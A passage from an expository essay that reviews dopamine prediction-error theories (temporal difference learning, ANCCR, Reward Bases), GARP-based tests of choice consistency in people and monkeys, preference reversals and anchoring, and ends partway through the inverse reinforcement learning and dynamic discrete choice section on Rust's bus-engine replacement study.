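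Even if novelty is itself a reward, it doesn't easily explain the response to the swap. B and D were equally familiar, so a rat that expected one and heard the other got as much novelty as it expected. A novelty reward that fades with repetition might explain why responses to predicted sounds shrank faster. Costa and colleagues add, however, that sounds trained this way don't act as rewards in other experiments.

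In the final test, rats with normal brains looked for food more after A than after C, but their dopamine responses in the accumbens were about the same for both sounds. If those responses reflected only inferred value, the response to A should have been larger.

Experiments that change dopamine activity support the view that dopamine signals more than reward. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, stimulating dopamine neurons produced learning even when no reward was involved. In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) presented a cue just after a reward instead of before it. Silencing dopamine neurons at the transition from reward to cue prevented the animals from learning about the cue. In *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent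 inhibition* (2022), changing the dopamine response to a new, unrewarded cue altered how well animals later learned about it.

A defender of the hypothesis can say that dopamine signals prediction errors about more than reward, but this gives up the part of the hypothesis that made dopamine useful for finding a reward function. An experimenter can no longer take a burst of dopamine in the accumbens as evidence that something was better than expected, because it could be a response to a sound the rat didn't expect. These results don't cast doubt on the existence of a reward function, since the rats still needed something to make food worth looking for.

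### Several errors at once

According to Dudhabhate and Costa, dopamine neurons that project to different regions have different genetic profiles and patterns of activity, and the activity of many doesn't resemble a reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, for example, air puffs and loud sounds also trigger dopamine release. Greenstreet and colleagues saw such threat responses in the same mice that showed action prediction errors, and suggest that two genetically distinct groups of neurons may be responsible.

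Even dopamine neurons that signal reward prediction errors can respond when one reward replaces another of similar size. In more complex tasks, different neurons track different variables, such as the animal's movements or its recent rewards. These findings challenge the claim that the brain learns from a single number, and modellers have tried to account for them in two quite different ways.

Rachel Lee and colleagues (2024) keep the single reward but split the animal's prediction into a sum of contributions from many features of its situation, such as its position in a maze or a light on the wall. In their model, each dopamine neuron calculates an error from one feature's contribution, and the errors add up to the ordinary δ. Neurons can therefore respond very differently as an animal runs through a maze and still respond alike to the reward at the end.

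The model in *Reward Bases* has separate prediction errors and learned values for different types of reward, such as food and water. In the model, the brain weights each learned value by how much the animal currently needs that type of reward, then adds up the results. Suppose a left lever has learned values of 3 for food and 0 for water, and a right lever has 0 for food and 2 for water. With weights of 1 for food and 0.2 for water, the left lever is worth 3 and the right one 0.4. If the animal eats its fill and gets thirsty, the weights might become 0.1 and 1, and the levers' values 0.3 and 2. The animal can change its preference immediately, without pressing either lever again.

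An ordinary temporal difference learner can't immediately revalue one reward, because its learned values combine food and water into one number and change only with experience. Dudhabhate and Costa cite an experiment in which making one reward less desirable immediately reduced dopamine responses to it. *Reward Bases* explains this result naturally, although a model with one reward that depends on hunger could also explain a weaker response to the food itself. A weaker response to a cue that predicts the food would be harder for that model to explain.

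If *Reward Bases* is right, the brain doesn't learn from a single number, but it still uses a common scale when it chooses. A person would then have several reward functions, or one whose output is a list. In Sripada's example, by contrast, an actor with trained tendencies uses a common scale to learn but not to choose. Costa and colleagues note that models like *Reward Bases* still track only rewards, so they don't account for prediction errors about neutral sounds.

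### A model that looks backwards

In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) argue that dopamine in the accumbens doesn't signal reward prediction errors. In temporal difference learning, an animal learns what follows each cue. Jeong and colleagues propose that the animal instead looks back for the cause after something important happens. They call their model *adjusted net contingency for causal relations* (ANCCR).

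Suppose that a mouse hears 60 tones in an hour and gets 6 drops of sugar water, each just after a tone. A simplified version of the model works like this:

1. At each drop, the mouse checks its recent memory for a tone. It finds one every time, so the backward association between sugar and tone is 100%.
2. It compares this with chance. If its memory goes back 3 seconds, it would find a tone at about 5% of randomly chosen moments (60 × 3 seconds out of 3,600). The tone therefore comes before sugar far more often than chance would produce.
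3. It turns the association around with Bayes' rule. The chance of sugar after a tone is the backward association multiplied by the ratio of drops to tones, or 1 × 6/60 = 10%.
4. If the link between tone and sugar is strong enough, the tone becomes important in its own right, and the mouse starts to look for what causes the tone.

In this model, dopamine signals how much the cause of the current event is worth learning. The cause of sugar is worth learning from the start, and the cause of the tone becomes worth learning too. Once the mouse has learned that the tone causes the sugar, the model lowers its response to sugar. Its output therefore often resembles δ, and in simulations it reproduces blocking and many other classic results.

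Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests in which the two theories should differ, using mice with a dopamine sensor in the accumbens. In the simplest, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, on average every 12 seconds. The first drop should produce the largest reward prediction error, because the mice had no reason to expect it. ANCCR predicts that the dopamine response will grow with experience, and it grew in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so the growth probably wasn't due to their gradually learning to like sugar.

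In another test, mice heard one tone, then a second, and then received sugar. The researchers suppressed dopamine neurons from the second tone until the sugar arrived. A temporal difference learner should then fail to learn, because the error that would pass value back to the first tone is missing. All the mice learned anyway. Temporal difference learning also predicts that the dopamine response will move gradually backwards from the reward to the cue during training. The researchers looked for this shift and did not find it, but another team had reported one that same year.

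ANCCR also correctly predicted when dopamine *ramps* occur, in which dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. Ramps are puzzling because a fully predicted reward should produce no prediction errors as the animal approaches it. In ANCCR, animals remember less of the past when events are close together, and this should produce ramps. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (2025), Floeder, Jeong and colleagues played mice an 8-second tone before giving them sugar water. Ramps appeared only when the tone changed pitch as the reward approached and the gap between trials was short, averaging 8 seconds instead of 55.

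If ANCCR is right, dopamine in the accumbens does not carry the reward prediction error, δ, and much research has misinterpreted it. But ANCCR assumes that some events are innately meaningful, and it does not explain why sugar is valuable. A nativist could accept the whole model and still say that the genome specifies which events matter.

### The argument over contingency

In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) defended temporal difference learning with a test that ANCCR seemed to fail. Mice learned that water followed odour A 75% of the time. The researchers then gave some of the mice water on previously blank trials, either without warning or after a new odour, C.

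| Extra water | Chance of water after A | Share of water that follows A | Licking after A | Dopamine response to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 100% | Unchanged | Not measured |
| Without warning | 75% | 50% | Fell | Fell |
| After odour C | 75% | 50% | Unchanged | Fell less |

Odour A comes before half of the water in both of the last two rows, so the backward association is the same. A model that relies on this association should therefore predict the same result for both groups of mice, but the groups behaved differently.

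Temporal difference learning can explain the difference if the time between trials has learned values of its own, as in Qian and colleagues' model. If a mouse had learned values only for the time between an odour and its outcome, extra water at other times should not change its response to A. Suppose that odour A has a learned value of 0.75 and γ = 1. If waiting is worth nothing, the error when A appears is 0.75. If water may arrive at any time without warning and waiting has come to be worth 0.3, the error is only 0.45.

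The result still depends on how the model represents the wait. One version, in which mice time the whole task perfectly, wrongly predicted a fall in both groups. Another version, designed by hand, matched the data. An artificial neural network trained on temporal difference errors formed its own representation, which was similar to the researchers' best design.

Jeong and colleagues' laboratory replied in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026), which argues that mice in the last row may have treated A and C as similar. All their water still came after *some* odour, which would then protect the association with A. The mice had learned about C unusually quickly, which is some evidence that they generalized between the odours. ANCCR can fit the results if generalization is added.

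The reply also reports a new test based on an old puzzle. A mouse stops licking after a tone that no longer brings sugar, but when the sugar returns, it relearns the connection much faster than it first learned it. ANCCR explains this because the backward association changes only when a reward arrives. A hundred tones without sugar teach the mouse that sugar is now rare, but not that sugar comes without the tone. If ANCCR is right, erasing the memory requires giving the mouse sugar without the tone.

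Mice learned that two tones, A and B, each brought sugar half the time. One group then heard only A, with no sugar, until they stopped licking. Another group also got no sugar after A, but kept getting it after B. After a later period in which neither tone brought sugar, the researchers restored it for both. The first group relearned A within a few trials, but the second took about as long as it had the first time. When the researchers repeated the second group's training but suppressed dopamine neurons whenever sugar arrived after B, the mice relearned A quickly.

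Defenders of prediction errors already explain fast relearning by suggesting that the mouse might infer that it is in a new situation and keep its old memory for when the original one returns. To test this, the researchers gave a third group five days of A without sugar, as in the first group, and only then gave them sugar after B. If the mice had preserved their memory of A during those five days, they should have relearned it quickly, but they relearned it slowly. Qian and colleagues' neural network also failed to reproduce the difference between the first two groups when applied to the new experiments.

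Slow relearning doesn't prove that a memory is gone. Forty per cent of the second group never relearned A. If erasure had returned those mice to their starting point, they should have been able to relearn it. They may instead have learned something new, such as that A is the tone to ignore. The results would then be less direct evidence of erasure, but the effect of suppressing dopamine at B's reward would still need explaining.

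### The time between rewards

Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) found in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* that the learning rate, α, increases with the time between rewards. Temporal difference models usually treat α as a number that researchers may choose to fit the data. Mice that heard a tone and got sugar about once a minute took 94 trials on average to start licking at the tone, while mice with ten minutes between trials took 8.8. Both groups needed about the same total training time. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second.

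ANCCR predicts that mice learn more from each reward when rewards are less frequent, because Bayes' rule requires the backward association and the rate of rewards to be measured over the same stretch of the past. If that stretch is an hour, each reward should contribute about 1/60 of the association when there are 60 rewards and about 1/6 when there are 6, so the mouse should learn ten times as much from each reward in the second case. This scaling held for gaps between trials of 30 seconds to 10 minutes. With an hour between trials, mice took 3.6 trials to learn, more than the predicted 1.3.

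Burke and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations for why mice learned faster from widely spaced trials. Mice that got only six trials a day, a minute apart, still learned slowly, so having fewer rewards each day couldn't by itself explain the faster learning. Extra tones between widely spaced trials didn't slow learning, and occasional drops of chocolate milk didn't slow it nearly as much as extra sugar water would have. A temporal difference model with its learning rate adjusted by the new rule came fairly close to the data, but it still needed more training time when the gaps were longer.

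*Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* offers another account centered on timing, in which learning depends on how much information a cue gives an animal about when rewards will be available. In one experiment it describes, mice could earn rewards except during an 80-second tone, and their dopamine changed sharply when the tone began and ended. Temporal difference learning would predict much the same, because expected reward falls when the tone begins and rises when it ends.

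### When an extended model is still a test

Jeong and colleagues concede that they can't rule out every temporal difference model, because researchers have unlimited freedom in choosing which states an animal represents. They say this freedom makes the theory currently unfalsifiable. For example, defenders of the theory have attributed dopamine ramps to sensory feedback that corrects the animal's uncertainty, to distortions in how the animal represents its progress, and to lapses of memory. Any of these explanations may be right, but if the theory can also explain the absence of ramps, neither result tests it.

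Extending a theory to explain new data is justified when the extension also makes a risky prediction about something else. Astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by adding an unseen planet, and then found Neptune where they had calculated it would be. Qian and colleagues' neural network meets this standard better than a hand-built set of states, because nobody chose its states to fit the data from the mice. For the same reason, its failure on the later experiments counts as evidence against it.

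ANCCR's supporters added generalization between odours to their model after seeing a result that contradicted it. The addition is reasonable, but they too would now have to say in advance how similar two odours must be for it to apply. The Harvard team could then repeat its experiment with cues as different as an odour and a flash of light. If mice no longer confused the cues, ANCCR would predict that licking after A falls in both groups.

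The experiments for and against ANCCR also come largely from two groups of laboratories. Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory in San Francisco led the four studies cited here that favour ANCCR, while Gershman and Naoshige Uchida at Harvard worked on the main defence of temporal difference learning. The two sides trained mice slightly differently, and small differences in the wait between trials can change what each model predicts. Caplin and Dean's axioms avoid some of this problem by testing every prediction error model at once, but they apply to lotteries that pay out in a single step, not to tasks with minutes of waiting.

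### Wanting and liking

The psychologist Kent Berridge has done the most to show why it is wrong to call dopamine the brain's pleasure chemical, as people often do. He measured pleasure by facial expressions. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter.

In 1989 Berridge, Isabel Venier and Terry Robinson used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine fibres that supply the striatum in a group of rats. The rats stopped eating and drinking, and would have starved if the researchers hadn't fed them through a tube. But when sugar water ran into their mouths, they licked their lips as much as healthy rats did. Berridge concluded that they still *liked* sugar but no longer *wanted* it. In later work, mice with a genetic change that gave them unusually high dopamine levels ran faster towards a sweet reward but didn't seem to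 enjoy it more.

Lip-licking is an imperfect measure of pleasure, since rats without a working forebrain do it too. It may show only that the brainstem has classified a taste as good. On a nativist view like Byrnes's, though, a reward function requires a brainstem circuit that does exactly this.

Berridge's experiment therefore refutes the idea that dopamine *is* reward, but not that it signals errors in predicting reward. The circuits behind liking might supply *r*. The prediction error account has more trouble explaining why the rats stopped eating. They had known for months that food was good, and losing a teaching signal shouldn't have made them forget it overnight. Dopamine seems to drive behaviour directly as well as train it. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), including Gershman and Uchida, reach a similar conclusion in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its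 role in learning*.

Wanting can also change without any new experience of the reward. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to turn away from it. The researchers then used drugs to deplete the rats' bodies of salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed up to it and nibbled it, although the salty water had always tasted disgusting to them. In a standard temporal difference learner, the lever's learned value would still have been negative. A model like *Reward Bases* can explain the change if the rats had stored the link between the lever and salt separately from how much they needed salt.

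People can want something without liking it. Someone with an addiction, for example, may go to great lengths for a drug they no longer enjoy. Their choices are a poor guide to their reward function if it is whatever produces liking, and a better guide if it is whatever produces wanting. In the second case, they may wish they didn't have the reward function that their choices reveal.

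## How consistent human and monkey choices are

An observer can summarise choices with a utility function only if the choices are reasonably consistent, whether they follow wanting or liking. Economists have tested consistency in thousands of people and a few monkeys, mostly with GARP and the efficiency index, on which 1 is a perfect score. Both species do well when an experimenter asks them the same kind of question many times. People are much less consistent when the experimenter asks about the same options in two different ways.

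### Splitting points between two accounts

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues tested 1,182 adults from a Dutch household panel. In each of 25 rounds, a participant saw a straight line on a graph and picked a point on it. One line might offer 80 points in a blue account, 40 in a red account, or any mix in between, so each extra red point meant giving up two blue ones. The computer then picked blue or red with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, the computer paid the participant for one round, at €0.25 a point. Each line works like a shopper's budget, with blue and red points as the goods.

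The average score was 0.881, so we would have to shrink the average participant's budgets by about 12% to remove the contradictions. About 23% of participants never contradicted themselves, and 45% scored above 0.95. People under 35 averaged 0.92, and those over 64 averaged 0.84.

Choi and colleagues also compared consistency scores with wealth in a sample of 517 households. After adjusting for income, education and other characteristics, they found that a household had about 18% more wealth on average if the person who handled its finances scored one standard deviation higher. The score therefore seems to measure more than how carefully people use a computer mouse, though the study can't show that consistency makes people richer.

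### Why a score needs a random chooser

A score of 0.881 means little by itself, because some sets of budgets make GARP almost impossible to violate. Choices can violate it only if the budgets cross. If a shopper's income changes but prices don't, her budgets never cross, so her purchases can't violate GARP as long as she always spends everything.

Even when budgets cross, the test may be weak. Suppose the shopper has $9 in a week when tea costs $1 a packet and coffee $2, and $9 again when the prices are swapped. Her choices contradict each other only if she buys fewer than 3 packets of the cheaper drink in both weeks. If she has no preferences and picks a random point on each budget line, she has a 1/3 chance of buying that little in any given week. She will therefore fail the test only 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of the time and pass it the other 8/9.

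With as many as 25 crossing lines, random choices almost never satisfy GARP. Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 people who chose at random, and all of them violated it. Their average score was 0.659, and only about 5% scored above 0.925, compared with more than half of the real participants.

The result of such a comparison depends on what we mean by random. In *GARP for Kids*, Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001) gave children and students 11 pages, each listing three to seven combinations of potato chips and fruit juice. Participants circled their favourite on every page and kept what they had chosen on one of them. The table compares the participants with two kinds of simulated chooser.

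| | Number tested | Average violations (out of 11) | No violations | Efficiency index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged about 7 | 31 | 4.3 | 26% | 0.93 |
| Aged about 11 | 42 | 2.1 | 62% | 0.96 |
| Aged about 21 | 55 | 2.0 | 65% | 0.94 |
| Random, all options equally likely | Simulated | 8.9 | Not given | 0.65 |
| Random, popular options more likely | Simulated | 8.3 | 2% | 0.75 |

The choosers in the last row have no preferences, but they pick each combination as often as the real participants did. That alone raises the index from 0.65 to 0.75. The 7-year-olds still did far better. Their index is almost the same as the undergraduates', although they committed twice as many violations, so most of their violations must have been small.

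Harbaugh and colleagues first tried using economics graduate students and faculty as the adult comparison group. These participants admitted afterwards that they had cared more about avoiding embarrassing violations than about the snacks. Most had picked all chips or all juice because they knew this guaranteed a pass.

### The same people in a supermarket

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, studied 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. In an experiment, the customers made 22 decisions about two accounts, much like those in the Dutch study. The researchers also analysed two years of the customers' monthly spending on meat and vegetables. The average consistency scores were almost the same, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket.

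The supermarket score was much less impressive when compared with scores for shuffled choices. The researchers kept each person's budgets the same but shuffled their spending shares between rounds or months. They counted someone as an approximate utility maximizer if fewer than 5% of the shuffled versions scored higher than the real choices. In the experiment 77% of people passed, but in the supermarket only 23% did. Dean and Martin (2011) had found much the same in another set of household purchases. The violations were small in absolute terms, but the households were only moderately more consistent than random choosers.

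Customers who scored well in the experiment did no better than others in the supermarket. Scores on different laboratory tasks were also only partly related. Another 302 customers divided money between two accounts, between themselves and a stranger, and between ham and tomatoes, and the correlations between their scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.41. These results are hard to reconcile with Choi and colleagues' suggestion that their score reflects a general ability to make good decisions. The score may instead reflect skill with abstract financial problems, which would help people save money but not buy vegetables.

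Changing tastes, which GARP counts as inconsistency, explain very little of the apparent randomness in supermarket purchases. Customers shifted towards vegetables in spring, for example, but combining a person's spring and autumn purchases lowered the score by only 0.012 on average, compared with 0.009 for combining two random sets of the same size.

### Which utility function fits?

A person who passes GARP may still have a very odd utility function. A participant who put every point in the blue account would score 1, even in rounds when red points were cheaper and just as likely to pay out. To detect such preferences, Choi and colleagues added to each person's choices a copy with the colours swapped. Someone who doesn't care about colour should remain consistent, but the average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

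*Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by using three accounts and 50 rounds. 16% of participants were perfectly consistent, and 63% scored above 0.95. When the utility function also had to favour any gamble that is better whatever one's attitude to risk, 28% scored above 0.95. When it had to be an expected utility, which weights the utility of each outcome by its probability, 16% did. Many researchers assume expected utility from the start, so they are assuming much more than GARP tests.

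The three accounts also made it possible to look for people like the earlier shopper with three baskets, whose choices went in a circle although no two of them conflicted. There were none, since everyone who violated GARP also made at least one pair of conflicting choices.

### Monkeys trading juices

Monkeys will make the same choice hundreds of times, so researchers can map their preferences in far more detail than humans'. In *Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility compatible with basic principles of revealed preference theory*, Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz (2017) let two rhesus monkeys choose between bundles containing set amounts of two drinks. The researchers kept one bundle the same. In the second, they raised the amount of one drink and varied the amount of the other until the monkey chose each bundle half the time. One monkey, for example, gave up about 0.2 ml of blackcurrant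 juice for an extra 0.1 ml of grape juice.

An *indifference curve* connects bundles that a monkey likes equally, like a contour line on a map with utility in place of height. The researchers drew 53 curves from 660 measured points. No two curves on the same map crossed, as we would expect from a consistent chooser, since a bundle can't have two different utilities. The shapes also fit the monkeys' tastes, since they needed extra blackcurrant juice to make up for more lemon juice, which they disliked.

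The researchers then used the maps to predict new choices. On average, the 228 new points fell within 0.02 to 0.04 ml of the predicted curves. In tests of transitivity, the monkeys chose against the predicted order in at most 13% of trials. When the researchers added a third bundle to a pair, the monkeys' favourite stayed the same.

A monkey's "favourite" bundle here is the one it chose most often, so these utility functions describe tendencies, and many single choices went against them. The maps also held only while the monkeys' needs stayed roughly the same. After a monkey had drunk 100 to 175 ml of grape juice, its curves changed shape. In *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019) found neurons that responded similarly to different bundles on the same curve. They stopped recording when a monkey's choices showed that it was getting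 full.

### Monkeys and gambles

Indifference curves require only an ordinal utility function. To measure a cardinal one with gambles, we also need the *independence axiom*. Under this axiom, if someone prefers one option to another, mixing each with the same third gamble should not change the preference.

Suppose a monkey prefers 0.25 ml of juice for certain to a 70% chance of 0.5 ml. If we halve both chances, it chooses between a 50% chance of 0.25 ml and a 35% chance of 0.5 ml. This halves both expected utilities without changing which is larger, so the monkey should still prefer the option with 0.25 ml.

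Researchers at the University of Cambridge gave three monkeys 36 tests each over several months. A monkey's preference reversed in 9 of the 108 tests (8%), and eight of those reversals came from one monkey. In 46% of the tests, the monkey's chance of choosing each option shifted significantly.

The 46% figure makes the monkeys look less rational than they were. Halving both chances also halves the gap between the expected utilities, and a noisy chooser picks the better option less reliably when the gap is smaller. In the formula used earlier for the monkey with two levers, halving the gap from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of choosing the better option from 73% to 62%. That shift is compatible with independence. Half of the tests were of this type. In the other half, the gap should have stayed the same, but the monkeys' choices still shifted significantly in 41% of them, which does count against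 independence. In the model that best fit all the choices, the monkeys maximized a value calculated with distorted probabilities.

This is a problem for utility measurements like those of Stauffer and colleagues, who assumed that the monkeys treated a 50% chance as 50%. If a monkey treats it as 40% instead, the amount of juice that they placed halfway up the utility scale, at 0.5, really has a utility of 0.4. The utility curve would then be wrong even if the monkey's choices were perfectly consistent.

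### Two answers about one pair of bets

All the experiments so far asked one kind of question. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked two kinds about the same bets. One of their pairs was:

- *Safe bet:* a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- *Long shot:* a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

In one pair of bets, the safe bet pays $3.95 on average and the long shot $3.94. When people chose which to play, many took the safe bet. When asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, the same people usually wanted more for the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students priced the long shot higher in every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet.

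Suppose a woman chooses a safe bet over a long shot, but would sell the safe bet for $3.80 and would want at least $6 for the long shot. She then prefers $5 to the safe bet, the long shot to $5, and the safe bet to the long shot. These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them.

These *preference reversals* have replicated very well. Lichtenstein and Slovic found them again among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that they were a product of careless experiments, for example because participants had no real money at stake. But when they paid people according to their answers, the prices contradicted 70% of the choices of the safe bet and only 13% of the choices of the long shot. (Plott later helped to design the experiment in which monkeys traded juices.)

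Random mistakes would not be this lopsided. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found that most reversals occurred because people overpriced the long shot. The $16 prize influences people more when they have to answer in dollars than when they choose. Some economists had blamed the reversals on the usual method of eliciting prices, which gives people a reason to answer honestly only if they satisfy the independence axiom. Tversky and his colleagues used a method that avoids this problem and still found reversals.

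In 1990, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu traded with people who reversed their preferences, so that each cycle of trades cost those people money. After a few cycles, most had learned to stop reversing their preferences.

### Prices from a Social Security number

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec argued in 2003 that even the general level of the prices people will pay can be arbitrary. They showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and chocolates. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their Social Security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would pay that much for each product, and then named the most they would pay. For the keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest digits offered $16. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for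 a trackball, and more for a fine wine than for an average one. The researchers called this *coherent arbitrariness*, because an irrelevant number had influenced all the prices but they were still sensible relative to each other.

This finding has replicated much less well than preference reversals. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported in 2012 that anchors had only very weak effects on prices for ordinary goods and lotteries. In 2014 Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated another of the original experiments, which asked people how much they would want to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. The effect was smaller than in the original and not statistically significant. A later meta-analysis found a moderate effect across all studies. Anchors probably affect the prices people name, but we shouldn't expect a random number to more than triple them.

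### How both findings can be true

Choi and colleagues suggest how people's choices can be consistent across budgets but inconsistent across bets. They suppose that a person's utility depends on the options and on something the observer doesn't see, which they call ω. For example, ω might be the outcome that the person treats as normal and compares the others with. The person's choices satisfy GARP if ω stays the same, but may violate it if ω changes between choices.

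A budget experiment keeps the screen, the question and the type of prize the same for 25 rounds, so ω probably changes little. Lichtenstein and Slovic changed ω when they switched from asking for choices to asking for prices. Each way of asking could produce a valid utility function, but the two functions would differ.

Anchors can also leave choices consistent. Suppose a high anchor doubles what a student would pay for every product. She would still rank the keyboard above the trackball and trade them at the same rate, so she would pass a GARP test that used only those products. To detect the anchor's influence, we would need to know what she would have offered with a different Social Security number.

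Slovic and others conclude that people often construct a preference when someone asks for one, using whatever the question makes prominent. This fits well with Hayden and Niv's suggestion that the brain calculates values only when it needs them. Plott proposed that people already have preferences and discover them through reflection and practice. Practice seems to help. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the average score rose from 0.967 in the first half of the rounds to 0.981 in the second half. The monkeys had months of training before most of their tests.

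But both views predict growing consistency. Someone who settles on a simple rule, such as always splitting the money evenly, also becomes more consistent, whether or not the rule reflects anything she wanted beforehand. To separate the two views, an experimenter could start groups with different anchors or kinds of question, give them plenty of practice, and see whether they end up with the same preferences. Ariely and his colleagues tried something like this with repeated auctions, in which people bid to listen to unpleasant noises for money. Bids within each group converged, but on a level that depended on the group's anchor. This favours the view that preferences are constructed, though the weak replication of their other noise experiment is a reason for caution.

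### Fitting one utility function to a person

The monkey experiments show how well a single utility function can work. A map of a monkey's preferences predicted its choices between new mixtures to within a few hundredths of a millilitre. But the drinks, the screen and the task had not changed. We could fit a utility function to thousands of a person's choices between bets, become very sure that she would choose the safe bet over the long shot, and still be wrong about which one she would sell for less.

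Combining her choices and prices in one data set wouldn't fix this. Most fitting methods treat contradictions as random errors that cancel out in a large sample, but preference reversals mostly go in one direction. The fitted function would therefore depend on the mix of questions she was asked. It would probably rank the safe bet higher with 90 choices and 10 prices, and the long shot higher with 10 choices and 90 prices.

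We could instead let the utility function depend on how the question is asked, for example by giving the size of the prize more weight when she has to name a price. This should work for differences that psychologists have already studied. But if we allow a new function for every situation, no choices can count as inconsistent, just as when we describe each option too finely, and we can't predict what she will do in a new situation. We also still wouldn't know which function to use if we wanted to give her the bet that is better for her.

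Another approach treats consistency as a starting assumption that data can override. *GARP-EFM* (2026) examines an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices, and only 20 of the people satisfied GARP. It trains a forecasting model on simulated, perfectly consistent consumers instead of fitting a utility function to each person's noisy choices. This may improve forecasts within the same task, but it doesn't address reversals between tasks, because the simulated consumers face only one kind of question.

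Before using a fitted function outside the task it was fitted to, a researcher can at least ask about a few of the same options in a second way. For the two bets, the researcher would ask for a choice between them and a price for each.

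## Inferring a reward function from a sequence of actions

Unlike a student's pricing of a bet or a monkey's choice of juice, many choices change what the chooser faces next. A maintenance manager who replaces a bus engine spends thousands of dollars this month to avoid trouble over the next several years. If we judged his options only by their effects this month, we would have to conclude that he enjoys buying engines, which is the same mistake as thinking that Miriam enjoys the needle in her flu shot.

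To infer a reward function from a sequence of actions, we have to look for one that makes the whole sequence sensible, given how each choice affects the later ones. Economists began working on this problem in the 1980s, under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. Computer scientists followed in 2000, when Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning. According to Rawat and Rust, economists mostly want to predict how people will respond to a new policy, while computer scientists want to train machines for tasks like scrambling an egg, which are much easier to demonstrate than to specify with a reward function.

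### One model with two explanations

Both fields work with the learned value of an action, Q(s, a). This is the reward the action brings now, plus the discounted learned value of the state it leads to, averaged over the states that might follow:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × average of V(s′)

The agent in these models has finished learning, so its learned values are correct. If it always took the action with the highest Q, it would do the same thing every time it was in the same state. People don't, so both fields use the *softmax* rule, which makes better actions more likely but not certain:

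π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) ÷ the sum of exp(Q(s, b)/σ) over all available actions b

Here π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and σ sets how noisy the choices are. With two actions and σ = 1, this is the formula we used for the monkey with two levers. Doubling σ has the same effect on the choices as halving the gap between the two learned values.

Economists explain the noise by supposing that the agent knows things the observer doesn't. In their models, each action carries a hidden bonus or penalty that changes every time, and the agent always picks the action with the highest total of reward and hidden amount. If the hidden amounts follow an extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities follow the softmax rule exactly from the observer's point of view. Computer scientists often suppose instead that the agent earns extra reward for being unpredictable, as measured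 by *entropy*, which is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and highest when all its actions are equally likely.

Suppose two actions both have a learned value of 5, and σ = 1. In the economist's model, the agent can expect 5.69 from this state because it can take the action with the larger hidden bonus. In the computer scientist's model, the agent chooses each action with equal probability, and the entropy of that choice adds 0.69 to the value of 5, which also gives 5.69. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two models always agree in this way, so we couldn't tell them apart from any record of states and actions.

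These explanations can still differ in what they imply about the agent. If the economists are right, every choice was the best one given what the agent knew. A second possibility is that the agent values entropy for its own sake, though Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone would. A third is that some of the choices were mistakes.

### Harold Zurcher's buses

Harold Zurcher ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month he decided whether to keep each bus's engine or replace it with a rebuilt one. Maintenance researchers usually start from the costs and work out the best time to replace a machine. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) worked in the other direction and tried to infer the costs Zurcher had in mind from his decisions.

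Rust had about ten years of monthly records for 104 buses, covering 8,156 decisions, of which only 60 were replacements. For each month he knew how far the bus had gone on its current engine and whether Zurcher replaced that engine. He also knew what a replacement cost the company. He did not know what the engines cost to run each month, when they broke down, or how much Zurcher worried about annoying the passengers.

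To fill these gaps, Rust made several assumptions:

- Zurcher minimized the expected discounted sum of all future costs, with a monthly discount factor of 0.9999.
- The monthly cost of running an engine rose in a straight line with its mileage. Rust set the cost for a new engine to zero, because adding the same amount to every month's cost would not change any decision.
- Zurcher had correct expectations about how quickly a bus would add miles.
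- Keeping and replacing an engine also had hidden costs that only Zurcher saw, such as a failed part or a full workshop. These were independent from month to month and followed the extreme value distribution.

Across the whole fleet, Zurcher replaced engines at mileages ranging from 82,400 to 387,300. Without the hidden costs, the model would predict that he replaced every engine of the same type at the same mileage.

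The estimation went roughly as follows:

1. Rust divided mileage into 90 steps of 5,000 miles and counted how many steps buses moved up in a month. For the buses bought in 1975, it was no steps 39% of the time, one step 60% of the time, and two steps 1% of the time.
2. He guessed two numbers, the cost of a replacement and the rate at which running costs rise.
3. For that guess, a computer worked out the learned values of keeping and replacing an engine at each of the 90 mileages.
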